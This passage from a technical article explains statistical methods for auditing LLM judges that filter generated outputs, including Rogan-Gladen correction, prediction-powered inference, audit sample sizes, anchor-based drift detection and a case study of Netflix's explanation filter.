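The weighted totals imply a base defect rate of 9.9%, a true accept rate of 95% and a false accept rate of 30%, all close to the true values. Without the weights, the same labels would give 32%, 71% and 5%. The 5% figure would be especially misleading because the judge actually accepts about six times that share of defects. The residual defect rate, 10 in 300 or 3.3%, needs no weights because it involves only accepted records, all sampled at the same rate.

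The false accept rate is the least certain of these estimates because it depends on ten records. The 95% interval for ten defects in 300 is about 1.6% to 6.0%. Even if the number of rejected defects were known exactly, the false accept rate could be from 17% to 43%. Further labels should therefore go mainly to accepted records.

A pilot can show where further labels are most useful. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) audits AI-generated labels that researchers want to use in a statistical analysis. In a pilot with 350 LinkedIn records, cases that the model had failed to flag caused an estimated 91% of the bias in the analysis, with a 90% interval of 58% to 99%, so the researchers labelled unflagged records in the next round. After they added a rule based on location, the estimate was 51%, with an interval of 13% to 84%. This estimate was too uncertain to favour either group, so the next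 round covered both flagged and unflagged records.

Sampling each stratum equally can waste labels when the aim is to estimate overall accuracy. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, grouped GPT-5.5's answers to multiple-choice questions by the model's confidence in them. With 200 labels, the estimated accuracy was typically off by 4.6 percentage points when each group got the same number of labels, and by 2.5 points when larger groups got more. The equal split undersampled the high-confidence group, which contained most of the answers. The model's confidence was badly calibrated, but this didn't bias the estimate, because the study used confidence only to group the answers and measured each group's accuracy with human labels.

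### Working back from the pass rate

If a team knows the judge's error rates, it can estimate the share of all outputs that are good from the pass rate *p* with the Rogan-Gladen correction introduced earlier, (*p* − *f*) / (*t* − *f*). In the running example, the judge's sensitivity (*t*) is 0.95 and its specificity is 0.70, so *f*, the share of defective outputs it accepts, is 0.30. The correction gives (0.885 − 0.30) / (0.95 − 0.30) = 90%. Bayes' rule then gives the defective share of the accepted outputs, 0.10 × 0.30 / 0.885 = 3.4%.

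Statisticians call the formula's denominator, *t* − *f*, Youden's *J*. When *J* is small, dividing by it magnifies any error in the other numbers. When the judge accepts good and bad outputs equally often, *J* is zero and the formula fails because, as *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* explains, such a measurement carries no information about the true share.

A weak judge might accept 95% of good outputs and 85% of bad ones, so that *J* is only 0.10. If 90% of outputs are good, it accepts 94% of all outputs. A team that estimates the true accept rate, the share of good outputs accepted, at 97% instead of 95% would conclude that 75% of outputs are good. If the team estimates it at 93%, the formula gives 113%, which is impossible. For the judge in the running example, the same two-point errors give 87% and 93%.

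The residual defect rate is even more sensitive. If the team assumed a true accept rate of 90% in the running example instead of 95%, it would calculate that 0.8% of accepted outputs are defective, when the real figure is 3.4%.

Errors of this size are common when labels are few, because *t* can be measured only on good outputs and *f* only on bad ones. A random sample of 200 outputs with a base defect rate of 10% contains about 20 bad ones, very few for estimating *f*. Crayton used 48 labels per prompt to correct the difference between two prompts' rates of unsupported claims. The corrected difference was 3.2 percentage points, with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7.

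Any report of a corrected estimate therefore needs an interval that accounts for the uncertainty in *t* and *f*. The interval Rogan and Gladen proposed is known to perform poorly, according to *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*. Lee and colleagues use a later version that adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each of the two error-rate counts to make it more reliable in small samples. In their simulations with 200 labels, it contained the true value about 95% of the time, as intended. They also show how to divide labels between good and bad outputs to make the interval shorter, although a team has to find enough bad outputs first.

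Restricting *t* and *f* to plausible ranges also steadies the estimate. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, calculate these ranges from the human labels, then find the combination of *t*, *f* and defect rate that best fits all the data. This reduced the average squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods, and by up to about 30% when they also grouped outputs by the judge's confidence. The gains were largest with few labels. The method introduces some bias if the true rates lie outside the ranges.

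### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, doesn't require *t* and *f*. It starts from the judge's pass rate on all outputs and uses a random human-labelled sample to measure how far the pass rate is from the truth:

estimate = pass rate on all outputs + (acceptable share in the sample − pass rate in the sample)

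Suppose people label 200 random outputs from the running example and find 184 good ones (92%), while the judge accepted 181 (90.5%). The judge's pass rate was 1.5 points too low in the sample, so we add 1.5 points to its 88.5% pass rate on the whole stream and estimate that 90% of outputs are good. The human labels alone would have given 92%, because the sample happened to contain slightly too many good outputs. We can see this from the judge's pass rate, which was higher in the sample than in the whole stream.

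A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much the verdicts count:

estimate = acceptable share in the sample + λ × (pass rate on all outputs − pass rate in the sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The best value for the running example is about 0.56, which gives an estimate of 90.9% for this sample. Fiedler (2026) points out in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that the best λ approaches zero as *J* does. PPI++ therefore uses only the human labels when the judge is useless, while Rogan-Gladen breaks down.

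*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives formulas for the precision of each method. The table uses them to give the 95% margin of error, in percentage points, for 10,000 verdicts and 200 random human labels when 90% of outputs are good.

| | Running example (*t* = 95%, *f* = 30%) | Weak judge (*t* = 95%, *f* = 85%) |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | ±4.2 | ±4.2 |
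| Rogan-Gladen | ±5.5 | ±33 |
| PPI | ±3.8 | ±5.0 |
| PPI++ | ±3.3 | ±4.1 |

Rogan-Gladen is less precise here than ignoring the judge. The difference was just as clear when Chen and colleagues tested the methods on people's votes between pairs of chatbots, with about 40 to 50 labels per pair. The 90% intervals were 76 to 96 points wide for Rogan-Gladen, 35 to 44 for PPI and 27 to 30 for PPI++.

For accept-or-reject verdicts, PPI++ with the best λ is equivalent in large samples to weighting the accepted and rejected groups by their true sizes. A team that has done the weighted audit described above therefore already has the benefit that PPI++ would get from the verdicts.

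Lee and colleagues nevertheless prefer Rogan-Gladen because it can handle a change in the share of good outputs. In their simulation, half of the outputs to be evaluated were good, while the share in the labelled set varied from 25% to 75%. PPI was biased whenever the two shares differed, but Rogan-Gladen was not. However, the simulation assumed that *t* and *f* stay constant, which is doubtful when a team reuses old error rates for a new generator.

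The two recommendations suit different kinds of labels. If the labels come from a random sample of the current stream, the shares in the sample and the stream differ only by chance, and PPI++ or simple weighting is the better choice. If a team has only an older or deliberately unbalanced labelled set, it can fall back on Rogan-Gladen, provided it has good reason to think the judge's error rates still apply.

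Both methods estimate the acceptable share of all outputs, whereas users of a filtered pipeline receive only the accepted ones. Rogan-Gladen can be extended to the accepted set with Bayes' rule, but errors in *t* and *f* carry over. PPI can be applied to accepted outputs alone, but their identical verdicts add no information, so the estimate is just the share of good outputs in the human-labelled sample. If the judge also gives scores, these still vary within the accepted set and can make the estimate more precise. Otherwise, the best way to measure the residual defect rate is to have people check a random sample of accepted outputs.

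### The audit of the chemical dataset

The audit of the PET recycling pipeline shows how much the choice of sample matters. Bin Javaid and colleagues reviewed 112 of the 296 benchmark records by hand, choosing them based on whether the judge agreed with a string-matching program that compares records with reference data.

| | Records | Reviewed | Judge right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge and program disagreed | 51 | 51 | 43 |
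| Both flagged the record | 12 | 12 | 4 |
| Both accepted the record | 233 | 49 | 49 |
| Total | 296 | 112 | 96 |

The paper reports an agreement rate of 85.7% (96 of 112), which is correct for the reviewed records but too low for the benchmark. All of the judge's mistakes were in the first two groups, which make up 56% of the reviewed records but only 21% of the benchmark. Each reviewed record in the third group represents 4.76 benchmark records, so the weighted agreement is (43 + 4 + 233) / 296, or 94.6%.

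Neither figure measures agreement on the full dataset of 3,942 records. The benchmark covers a single recycling reaction with one class of catalyst, while the full dataset covers several reactions and many catalysts. The judge also accepted only 67.5% of the full dataset, compared with at least 79% of the benchmark, where both graders accepted 233 of the 296 records.

All 49 reviewed records were correct, but the group could still contain errors. By the method used earlier to set thresholds, the 95% upper limit on the defect rate is about 6% (0.941⁴⁹ = 0.05). In the benchmark itself, as many as 12 of the 184 unreviewed records in this group could be wrong.

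That limit also applies only to records that both graders accepted. The full run had no reference data and therefore no second grader, so the accepted records include some that the program would have flagged. The judge was wrong on 8 of the 51 disagreements, and the totals don't show how many of those errors were false accepts. The audit therefore gives no estimate of the defect rate in the 2,661 accepted records. Reviewing a random sample of 300 of them without the verdicts would provide one, and reviewing a smaller sample of the 1,281 rejected records would show roughly how many good ones the judge rejected.

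Bin Javaid and colleagues conclude that human review is most efficient when it covers only records on which the two graders disagree. But in their data, the judge did worst on the records that both graders flagged, and reviewing only disagreements would have missed all eight of its false rejects among them.

### How many accepted outputs to review

As the section on thresholds explained, finding no defects in an audit of 299 accepted outputs shows with 95% confidence that the residual defect rate is below 1%. But a pipeline with a true rate of 0.5% would pass this audit only 22% of the time. A larger audit can allow a few defects and still support the same conclusion.

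| Defects allowed | Outputs to review | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.5% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 55% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 76% |
| 3 | 773 | 46% | 93% |
| 5 | 1,049 | 57% | 98% |

With these plans, a pipeline whose true defect rate is 1% or more passes at most about 5% of the time. For a limit of 0.1%, the sample sizes are roughly ten times as large. The team has to choose the plan in advance. If it starts with 299 outputs, finds one defect and then extends the audit to 473, the pipeline gets a second chance to pass, and the 95% confidence no longer holds.

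Estimating the residual defect rate, like showing that it is below a limit, takes many labels. If the rate is about 3.4%, reviewers need to check about 1,260 accepted outputs to estimate it to within one percentage point, or about 315 to within two.

The false accept rate takes a larger sample to measure because only defective outputs count toward it. Estimating a rate of 30% to within 10 percentage points requires about 81 defective outputs. With a base defect rate of 10%, a simple random sample would need about 810 outputs to include that many, and with a rate of 2%, it would need more than 4,000. A team with a small budget may do better to measure the residual defect rate well and accept a rough estimate of the false accept rate.

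### When LLM-assisted auditing saves labels

A team can spend its human labels on checking outputs directly, or on measuring a judge's error rates so that the judge can evaluate many more outputs. Choi and colleagues compare the two for the Rogan-Gladen correction. If *g* is the acceptable share of all outputs, the number of labels needed for a direct audit, divided by the number needed with the judge, is:

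*g*(1 − *g*)(*t* − *f*)² / (*g*√(*t*(1 − *t*)) + (1 − *g*)√(*f*(1 − *f*)))²

Using the judge saves labels only if this ratio is above one. In the running example it is 0.65, so measuring the judge would take about one and a half times as many labels as checking outputs directly. The formula assumes that the team can find as many good and bad outputs as it needs without extra work, which biases the comparison in the judge's favour.

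Choi and colleagues calculated the ratio for 56 pairings of a judge with another model on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Only six were above one. The highest was 1.45, for GPT-5.5 judging the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but the ratio for that pairing was 0.25, so using this judge would take four times as many labels as a direct audit. On a similar test with images, none of the pairings saved labels.

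Judge calls also cost money, so using a judge lowers the total cost only if human labels are expensive enough. For the six successful pairings, Choi and colleagues calculated break-even prices ranging from $0.09 to $21.55 per human label.

Lee and colleagues' results help explain why so few pairings succeeded. By their formula, even a judge that correctly classifies 90% of good outputs and 90% of bad ones saves labels only if between 17% and 83% of all outputs are good. In a pipeline worth deploying, more than 83% will often be good. None of the seven judges they tested on votes between chatbots would have saved labels, though GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark.

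These results count against Rogan-Gladen more than against using a judge at all. In the running example, 200 labels with PPI++ are as informative as about 315 labels without the judge. The gain depends on how strongly verdicts correlate with human labels, and it shrinks when there are too few labels to estimate λ well. It applies only to the estimate for all outputs, because verdicts add no information within the accepted set.

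Language models can also help teams choose which outputs people should check. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) combines several judges' assessments with random human audits that adapt as labels come in. "Anytime-valid" means a team can look at the result after every label and stop when it is precise enough, which an ordinary fixed-size audit does not allow. In tests with target budgets of 500, 1,000 and 1,500 labels, the method needed fewer labels than the methods it was compared with, especially at the smallest budget.

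The guarantee held even when the researchers made the judges systematically biased or made all of them fail on the same 8% of cases. The guarantee depends on choosing outputs for human review at random, so inaccurate judges can make the audit more expensive but can't invalidate it.

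## Detecting changes in the judge, the generator and the inputs

An audit measures a pipeline's error rates at the time of the sample. Those rates can change later if a provider updates the judge, a developer replaces the generator or different documents start to arrive. The first sign is often a change in the pass rate, which doesn't show the cause.

Suppose the pass rate in the running example falls from 88.5% to about 85%. The table gives three possible explanations. The third uses the earlier split between common and unusual sources. Counts are per 10,000 records.

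| | Pass rate | Residual defect rate | Good records rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 88.5% | 3.4% | 450 |
| Judge accepts 91% of good records instead of 95% | 85% | 3.5% | 810 |
| Generator gets 15.4% of records wrong instead of 10% | 85% | 5.4% | 423 |
| Unusual sources supply 20% of records instead of 10% | 85% | 5.8% | 667 |

If the judge has become stricter, the accepted data is about as clean as before, and the team should restore the old judge or lower the threshold. If the generator or the inputs have changed instead, lowering the threshold would let even more errors through.

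A steady pass rate can also hide a problem, because the effects of a worse generator and a more lenient judge can cancel out.

To check for changes in the judge, a team can have the current judge repeatedly score an anchor set, a fixed group of human-labelled outputs. Because the outputs and labels stay the same, a lasting change in the scores means that the judge has changed, which is called judge drift.

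If the anchor scores are steady, a fall in the first-attempt pass rate points to the generator or its inputs. Kong, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations*, interpret a sustained fall this way for a filter at Netflix. The final pass rate is much less sensitive because most items that fail at first pass on a retry. If all items were equally hard, a fall in the first-attempt rate from 88.5% to 80% would lower the pass rate after three retries from 99.98% to only 99.84%.

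Running the current generator on a fixed set of old inputs can then show whether the generator got worse or the inputs got harder. A human audit of fresh outputs is still needed to measure how many defects reach the accepted data, which anchors and pass rates don't show. If the budget allows, the audit can give separate figures for each kind of source.

### What a new version of a judge changes

*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) used three pairs of successive open models to test whether a newer judge is stricter, as teams often expect. Each pair scored the same machine-learning research proposals, including 48 that served as anchors.

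Qwen 3.6 was about a third of a standard deviation more lenient than Qwen 3.5. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 by 0.30 standard deviations on the anchors, but by only 0.11 on ordinary proposals, a difference that could be due to chance. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave a single score to 93% of the proposals. If a pipeline kept the top 30% of proposals, replacing Mistral-Small 3.1 with 3.2 would change 59% of the selection, and replacing Qwen 3.5 with 3.6 would change 37%.

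The Mistral failure would be easy to miss because only the final score had stopped varying. Every reply had the right format, and the judge wrote a different critique for each proposal. When prompted to list defects without giving a score, the judge still listed more for the flawed proposals than for the clean ones. Rewording the prompt restored some of the variation, and the same judge scored code reviews without this problem, so the failure depended on the task and the prompt as well as the model.

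Zhang and Yang recommend scoring a set of labelled anchors before switching, which takes about 200 judge calls. The right response depends on the result:

- If all scores have moved by a similar amount, the team can recalibrate the threshold.
- If the outputs are now in a different order, no new threshold will reproduce the old decisions. The team has to score the outputs again with the new judge and measure its error rates afresh.
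- If most outputs get the same score, the team should keep the old judge.

They set the exact cut-offs for this check after seeing some of the data, but the check also gave matching diagnoses on two later pairs of commercial models.

Other studies found the effects of updates just as hard to predict. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested five updates to judges that score essays. All five changed how severe the judge was, but the direction and size of the change varied even within one model family. A standard measure of agreement rose from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5, then fell with 4.6. These were hosted models, so the cause could have been the model itself or the software that runs it. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared successive sizes of Qwen3 and successive releases of MiniMax. Only the step from 1.7 billion to 4 billion parameters in Qwen3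 was a robust improvement.

A team can avoid some unexpected model changes by requesting a specific version, because a general model name may later point to a different model.

### Testing anchors continuously

Anchors can also reveal unannounced changes, but checking them constantly makes false alarms more likely. A common method compares the recent gap between the judge's scores and the human labels with the old gap, and raises an alarm if chance would produce such a difference less than 5% of the time. That threshold is reasonable for a single test, but if software repeats the test after every new score, each repeat adds another chance of a false alarm. Yitao Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, found that this method raised false alarms on 75% of streams in which nothing had changed. On streams where the judge did change, 16 of 60 alarms came before the change.

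Li's alternative works like a series of bets:

1. Before monitoring starts, people label 200 outputs and the judge scores them. Software converts each gap between judge and human to a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means they agree, and stores the average as a baseline.
2. After every five new items, the current judge scores one randomly chosen anchor.
3. The software bets that the gap will be above the baseline. An imaginary account starts at 1, and each result multiplies it by 1 + λ × (gap − baseline). The size of the bet, λ, depends only on earlier results. A second account bets that the gap will be below the baseline.
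4. If an account reaches a fixed limit, the software raises an alarm.

While the judge stays the same, the gap equals the baseline on average, so the account is not expected to grow. Jean Ville proved in 1939 that the chance of such an account ever reaching 100 is at most 1 in 100, no matter how often anyone checks it. This makes the test anytime-valid, like the adaptive audit described earlier. Li ran ten accounts, two for each of five quality criteria, each with a limit of 100, so the chance of any false alarm was at most 10%.

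Suppose the baseline is 0.5 and the judge becomes more lenient, so that every gap is now 0.6. With λ at 1, each anchor multiplies the account by 1.1, so the account passes 100 after 49 anchors, or about 245 new items. Detection usually takes longer because real gaps vary and the software has to learn how much to bet.

Li tested the method on human-rated assistant responses and summaries, simulating 60 streams of 1,200 items for each. After item 300 in each stream, Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, which made the scores slightly more lenient. The table shows how many of the 60 changes the method detected.

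| Anchors | One anchor scored every | Assistant responses | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 items | 4 | 4 |
| 150 | 8 items | 37 | 23 |
| 200 | 5 items | 60 | 50 |

A traditional detector, calibrated to limit false alarms, caught the same change in only 8% of the assistant-response streams and 40% of the summary streams.

With 200 anchors, the median delay before an alarm was 498 items for responses and 555 for summaries. During that delay, a runtime filter whose judge had become more lenient would let through more defective outputs. The anchors would also add one judge call for every five outputs, a 20% increase in calls if the judge already checks each output once.

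### Deciding which part changed

Li's system also monitors the quality of new items. A cheap judge scores all of them, the main judge scores a sample, and a second set of accounts is used to detect falling scores. If only the quality alarm goes off, Li's rule attributes the change to the product, which in a filter could mean a worse generator or harder inputs. If only the anchor alarm goes off, the rule attributes the change to the judge. When both go off, it also attributes the change to the judge if the anchor alarm comes first or follows the quality alarm within a set number of items (the guard window), because a changed judge makes the quality scores unreliable.

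In the Gemini test, the rule never classified the change of judge as a decline in the product, partly because the quality monitor reacts only to falling scores and the new judge gave higher ones. For a harder test, Li kept the same model but told it to choose the lower score when in doubt. The product also got worse in half of the 120 streams of responses scored by this stricter judge. The rule wrongly attributed the lower scores to the product alone in 29 streams with a guard window of 50 items, and in 10 with a window of 300. On summaries, where the new prompt lowered scores more, these errors fell from 5 to none.

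Using too few anchors can be worse than missing an alarm, because a team may mistake a change in the judge for a change in the product and roll back a healthy generator. Li artificially lowered the judge's scores and used only 50 anchors, scoring one every 20 items. The quality monitor usually raised an alarm long before the anchors did, and the rule attributed 48 of 60 changes to the product when they were entirely due to the judge.

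The anchors have limitations too. Li's test combines all topics, so it is less sensitive to a change that affects only one, such as the judge's treatment of code. The human labels can go out of date if the team changes its idea of a good output. For an accept-or-reject filter, the anchor set also needs more bad outputs than a random sample usually contains.

### When the generator changes and the judge does not

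A judge can pass every anchor check and still become less accurate on the outputs it actually receives. Jiapeng Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, measured this with 35 versions of a coding agent, each of which used a different model or configuration and tried to fix the same 250 software issues. Three judges, GPT-5 mini, GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash, saw each issue and the proposed fix and decided whether the fix worked. The project's own tests supplied the reference answer.

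The judges accepted wrong fixes more often when they came from better agents. When Li compared failed fixes for the same issues, the false accept rate was 21 to 26 percentage points higher for the top half of agents than for the bottom half. The rank correlation between an agent's success rate and the judges' false accepts averaged 0.82. Good fixes from better agents also passed more often, but the increase was smaller, so the judges became worse at separating good fixes from bad ones. A follow-up on the same issues with eight versions of another agent, OpenHands, showed the same pattern.

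These results show an association but don't prove that greater ability caused the errors. The tests can also be wrong. GPT-5.5, which was not given the test results, disagreed with them on 41 of 175 failed fixes that most judges had accepted. But such disagreements were no more common for strong agents, so they don't seem to explain the pattern. No human engineer has reviewed the fixes.

An anchor set can't reveal this problem because it contains only old outputs. If a new generator made half as many errors in the running example but the false accept rate rose from 30% to 55%, the residual defect rate would fall from 3.4% to only 3.0%, not to the 1.6% calculated earlier.

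False rejects can also change with the generator. Jiapeng Li had GPT-6 Sol judge customer-service conversations by two older models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. On retail tasks, Claude's success rate was 9 points higher under the benchmark's scoring, but GPT-6 Sol rated GPT-4o 17.8 points higher. Under the written policy, agents were not allowed to use a tool and reply to the customer in the same turn. Claude broke this rule in every conversation, and GPT-4o broke it much less often. The benchmark's scoring did not take the rule into account. GPT-6 Sol cited it in 31.7% of its rejections of Claude's successful conversations and in none of its rejections of GPT-4o's. The judge may have been right about the policy, but a team that cared only about the result would lose many good outputs after switching to Claude, and anchors written by GPT-4o would give little warning.

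### Old error rates and new thresholds

Reusing the judge's old error rates for a new generator can make an estimate much worse. Jiapeng Li selected 20 pairs of successive agent versions and compared the improvement estimated with each judge to the improvement in test results. The uncorrected estimates were off by 3.8 points on average. When Li corrected the new version's pass rate using error rates measured on the old version, the average error rose to 19.5 points. The correction made the estimate worse in 59 of 60 combinations of judge and version pair.

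The Rogan-Gladen correction can magnify the effect of a change in the judge's error rates because it divides by *t* − *f*, the judge's accept rate on good outputs minus its accept rate on bad ones. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of the old generator's good fixes and 60% of its bad ones. The new generator succeeds on 60% of issues, but its bad fixes are more convincing and 70% of them pass. The judge then accepts 82% of its fixes. With the old rates, the correction gives (0.82 − 0.60) / (0.90 − 0.60), or 73%, which is 13 points too high. The 10-point rise in the false accept rate added four points to the pass rate, and dividing by 0.30 more than tripled that error.

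Some of the damage would occur even if the judge's error rates were stable, because the measured rates are estimates and the correction also magnifies their sampling errors. In simulations where the judge's errors depended on the issue but not on the agent, reusing the old rates multiplied the average error by 1.7, compared with an actual factor of 5.2.

If the judge gives a score, a new threshold may fix much of the problem. Iyengar first looked at ordinary programming tests, which only pass or fail a program. Across 17 models, the false accept rate (the share of wrong programs that passed a basic set of tests) rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o, and its rank correlation with model accuracy was 0.97.

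Iyengar then studied 19 reward models, which give answers a numerical score, on mathematics problems. With a fixed threshold, 16 of them passed more wrong answers from Llama-3.1-70B than from the weaker Llama-3.1-8B. The stronger model's answers generally scored higher, whether right or wrong. Iyengar then set a separate threshold for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed. With these thresholds, only 9 of the 19 reward models passed more wrong answers from the stronger model, about what chance would produce.

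To set such a threshold, a team needs outputs from the new generator that are labelled as correct. Reward models are trained to give scores, so the result may not fully apply to a prompted judge whose scores cluster around a few values. A judge that returns only "accept" or "reject" has no threshold to adjust, and the team has to measure its error rates again.

### How much to audit

When a filter accepts outputs without review, nobody learns whether they were good. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* examines the same problem for product changes that a company releases based on test scores. In its simulation, the changes with the best scores eventually stop helping users. The company still runs user trials on changes with middling scores, but monitoring those trials reveals the problem in only 1.7% of runs. When the company also runs trials on a random 40% of the changes it would otherwise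 have released without one, it finds the problem in 96% of runs.

A filter that sends only uncertain outputs to people has the same weakness, so a random audit has to include confident accepts. Any audit rate above zero will eventually provide evidence, and a higher rate will provide it sooner. The simulation's 40% rate was high because the company released only about 19 changes per period. A pipeline that accepts thousands of outputs a week can review a much smaller share.

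Suppose a team in the running example reviews 300 random accepted records a week and investigates if at least 18 are defective. At the normal defect rate of 3.4%, chance alone triggers an investigation in 1.5% of weeks. If the rate doubles, the audit has a 74% chance of triggering one in any given week and a 93% chance within two weeks. The 300 reviewed records are 3% of accepted records if the pipeline accepts 10,000 a week, and only 0.3% if it accepts 100,000.

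But over a year of weekly audits, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 55%. The team can respond to the first alarm by reviewing another sample, or use an anytime-valid test on the audit results.

### The filter at Netflix

Kong and colleagues describe the most complete published example of such monitoring. At Netflix, a language model writes short explanations of why a film or series might suit a viewer, usually by comparing it with something the viewer has watched. During the experiments, it produced hundreds of thousands of explanations a week. Many viewers can see the same explanation, so one false accept can reach a large audience.

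The filter uses a separate judge prompt for each of three criteria. Each judge returns a pass or fail with a reason, and an explanation must pass all three. If it fails, the generator receives the reason and tries again. After three retries, the system drops the explanation, because Netflix considers a bad explanation worse than a missing one. Over 75% of explanations passed within this limit. In a test of four generators, the three strong ones achieved at least 80% of the possible gain from retries within three or four attempts. The weakest still had a pass rate below 50% after 12 attempts.

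To develop the judges, the team collected about 900 human-labelled explanations, 54% of which were bad. A language model repeatedly revised each judge's instructions, and the team kept the version with the highest score:

score = 3 × specificity + true accept rate + agreement on reasons

Specificity is the share of bad explanations that the judge rejects. Agreement on reasons is the share of bad explanations that the judge rejects for the same reason as the human rater. This agreement matters because the generator uses the judge's reason to revise.

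The three-to-one weight applies to rates, so its effect depends on how common bad explanations are. A one-point gain in specificity offsets a three-point loss in the true accept rate. If 10% of outputs are bad, this means rejecting 27 more good outputs per 1,000 to stop one more bad one. On the team's test set, where more than half of the explanations were bad, the ratio is less than three to one. Retries recover some of the rejected good outputs, but another team should calculate the ratio for its own defect rate before copying the weights.

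Each week during the experiments, people reviewed about 300 explanations. The sample included ones that passed at once, ones that passed after revision and ones that the system dropped, with extra weight on new titles. At least three people rated each explanation, and the majority decided the correct label. The team then compared the judge and each rater with the majority on all three measures in the score. An alert occurs if:

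judge's result < average rater's result − 2 × standard deviation between raters

For example, if three raters have specificities of 92%, 88% and 84%, the average is 88%, the standard deviation is 4 points and the judge needs at least 80%. This minimum drops when raters disagree more, so the judge doesn't fail just because the week's sample is hard. But with raters at 96%, 86% and 76%, the judge would need only 66%, and a serious decline could go unnoticed. Three raters are also too few to estimate a standard deviation well.

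The rule measures how the judge compares with people, which is different from the residual defect rate. A team can use the same labels to measure both, but it has to weight the sample as described in the section on audits.

An alert triggers another round of tuning. A person must approve the new instructions before they go live, and the team keeps the old ones in case it needs to restore them. The team also applies the alert rule separately to new titles, where a change in inputs is likely to appear first.

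Reading the sampled explanations revealed problems that the measures missed. Some explanations passed all three criteria but were still confusing. Others compared stand-up specials that had similar tags but came from very different cultural contexts. When such a pattern recurs, the writing experts revise the guidelines for both the raters and the judges.

In a five-week test with tens of millions of mobile app users, some saw the explanations and others saw none. With explanations, viewing of titles new to the user rose by 0.2%, and sessions in which the user found something to play rose by 0.3%. Both differences were statistically significant, and no users escalated complaints about the quality of the explanations. The test compared filtered explanations with no explanations, so it doesn't show how much the filter contributed.

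The monitoring is also largely untested. It raised no alerts during the five weeks, so the team has never had to retune a judge in response to one. The experiments lasted months, while the monitoring is meant to catch changes over years. Netflix has not disclosed the three criteria or the models it uses, which makes the results hard for others to reproduce.

### When to audit again, roll back or pause

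The team should audit fresh outputs before relying on the old threshold or error rates if the generator model, its prompt or the judge has changed. It should do the same after a marked change in the mix of sources or a lasting rise or fall in the first-attempt pass rate. A more lenient judge would raise the pass rate even if the outputs had not improved.

An audit that compares two generators needs many labels. Suppose two versions get different results on a quarter of 300 test tasks and their success rates differ by five points. Jiapeng Li estimates that detecting that difference reliably takes about 217 tasks with trusted results for both versions, and that also using a judge's verdicts reduces this only to about 202.

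A rollback makes sense when the evidence points to one recent change. If an anchor alarm follows an update to the judge, the team can restore the old version and score the anchors again to confirm that the problem is gone. If the anchor scores are steady and a new generator does worse on the fixed set of old inputs, the team should roll back the generator. If the provider has withdrawn the old judge, the team has to calibrate the replacement on new labels.

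The team should pause automatic acceptance when it no longer has a reliable judge, for example because nearly all outputs get the same score and no earlier version is available. It should also pause when an audit shows that the defect rate among accepted outputs is above the agreed limit. If the limit is 5%, 25 defects in a random sample of 300 are enough to justify a pause, since the 95% confidence interval for the rate starts at about 5.5%. During the pause, outputs can wait or go to human reviewers.

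Outputs the filter has already accepted may need checking too. If each record includes the judge's version and the time of the verdict, the team can find the outputs accepted since the change. If the date of the change is unknown, the search should go back well before the alarm, because even the best-equipped monitor in Yitao Li's test typically needed about 500 items to detect a more lenient judge.
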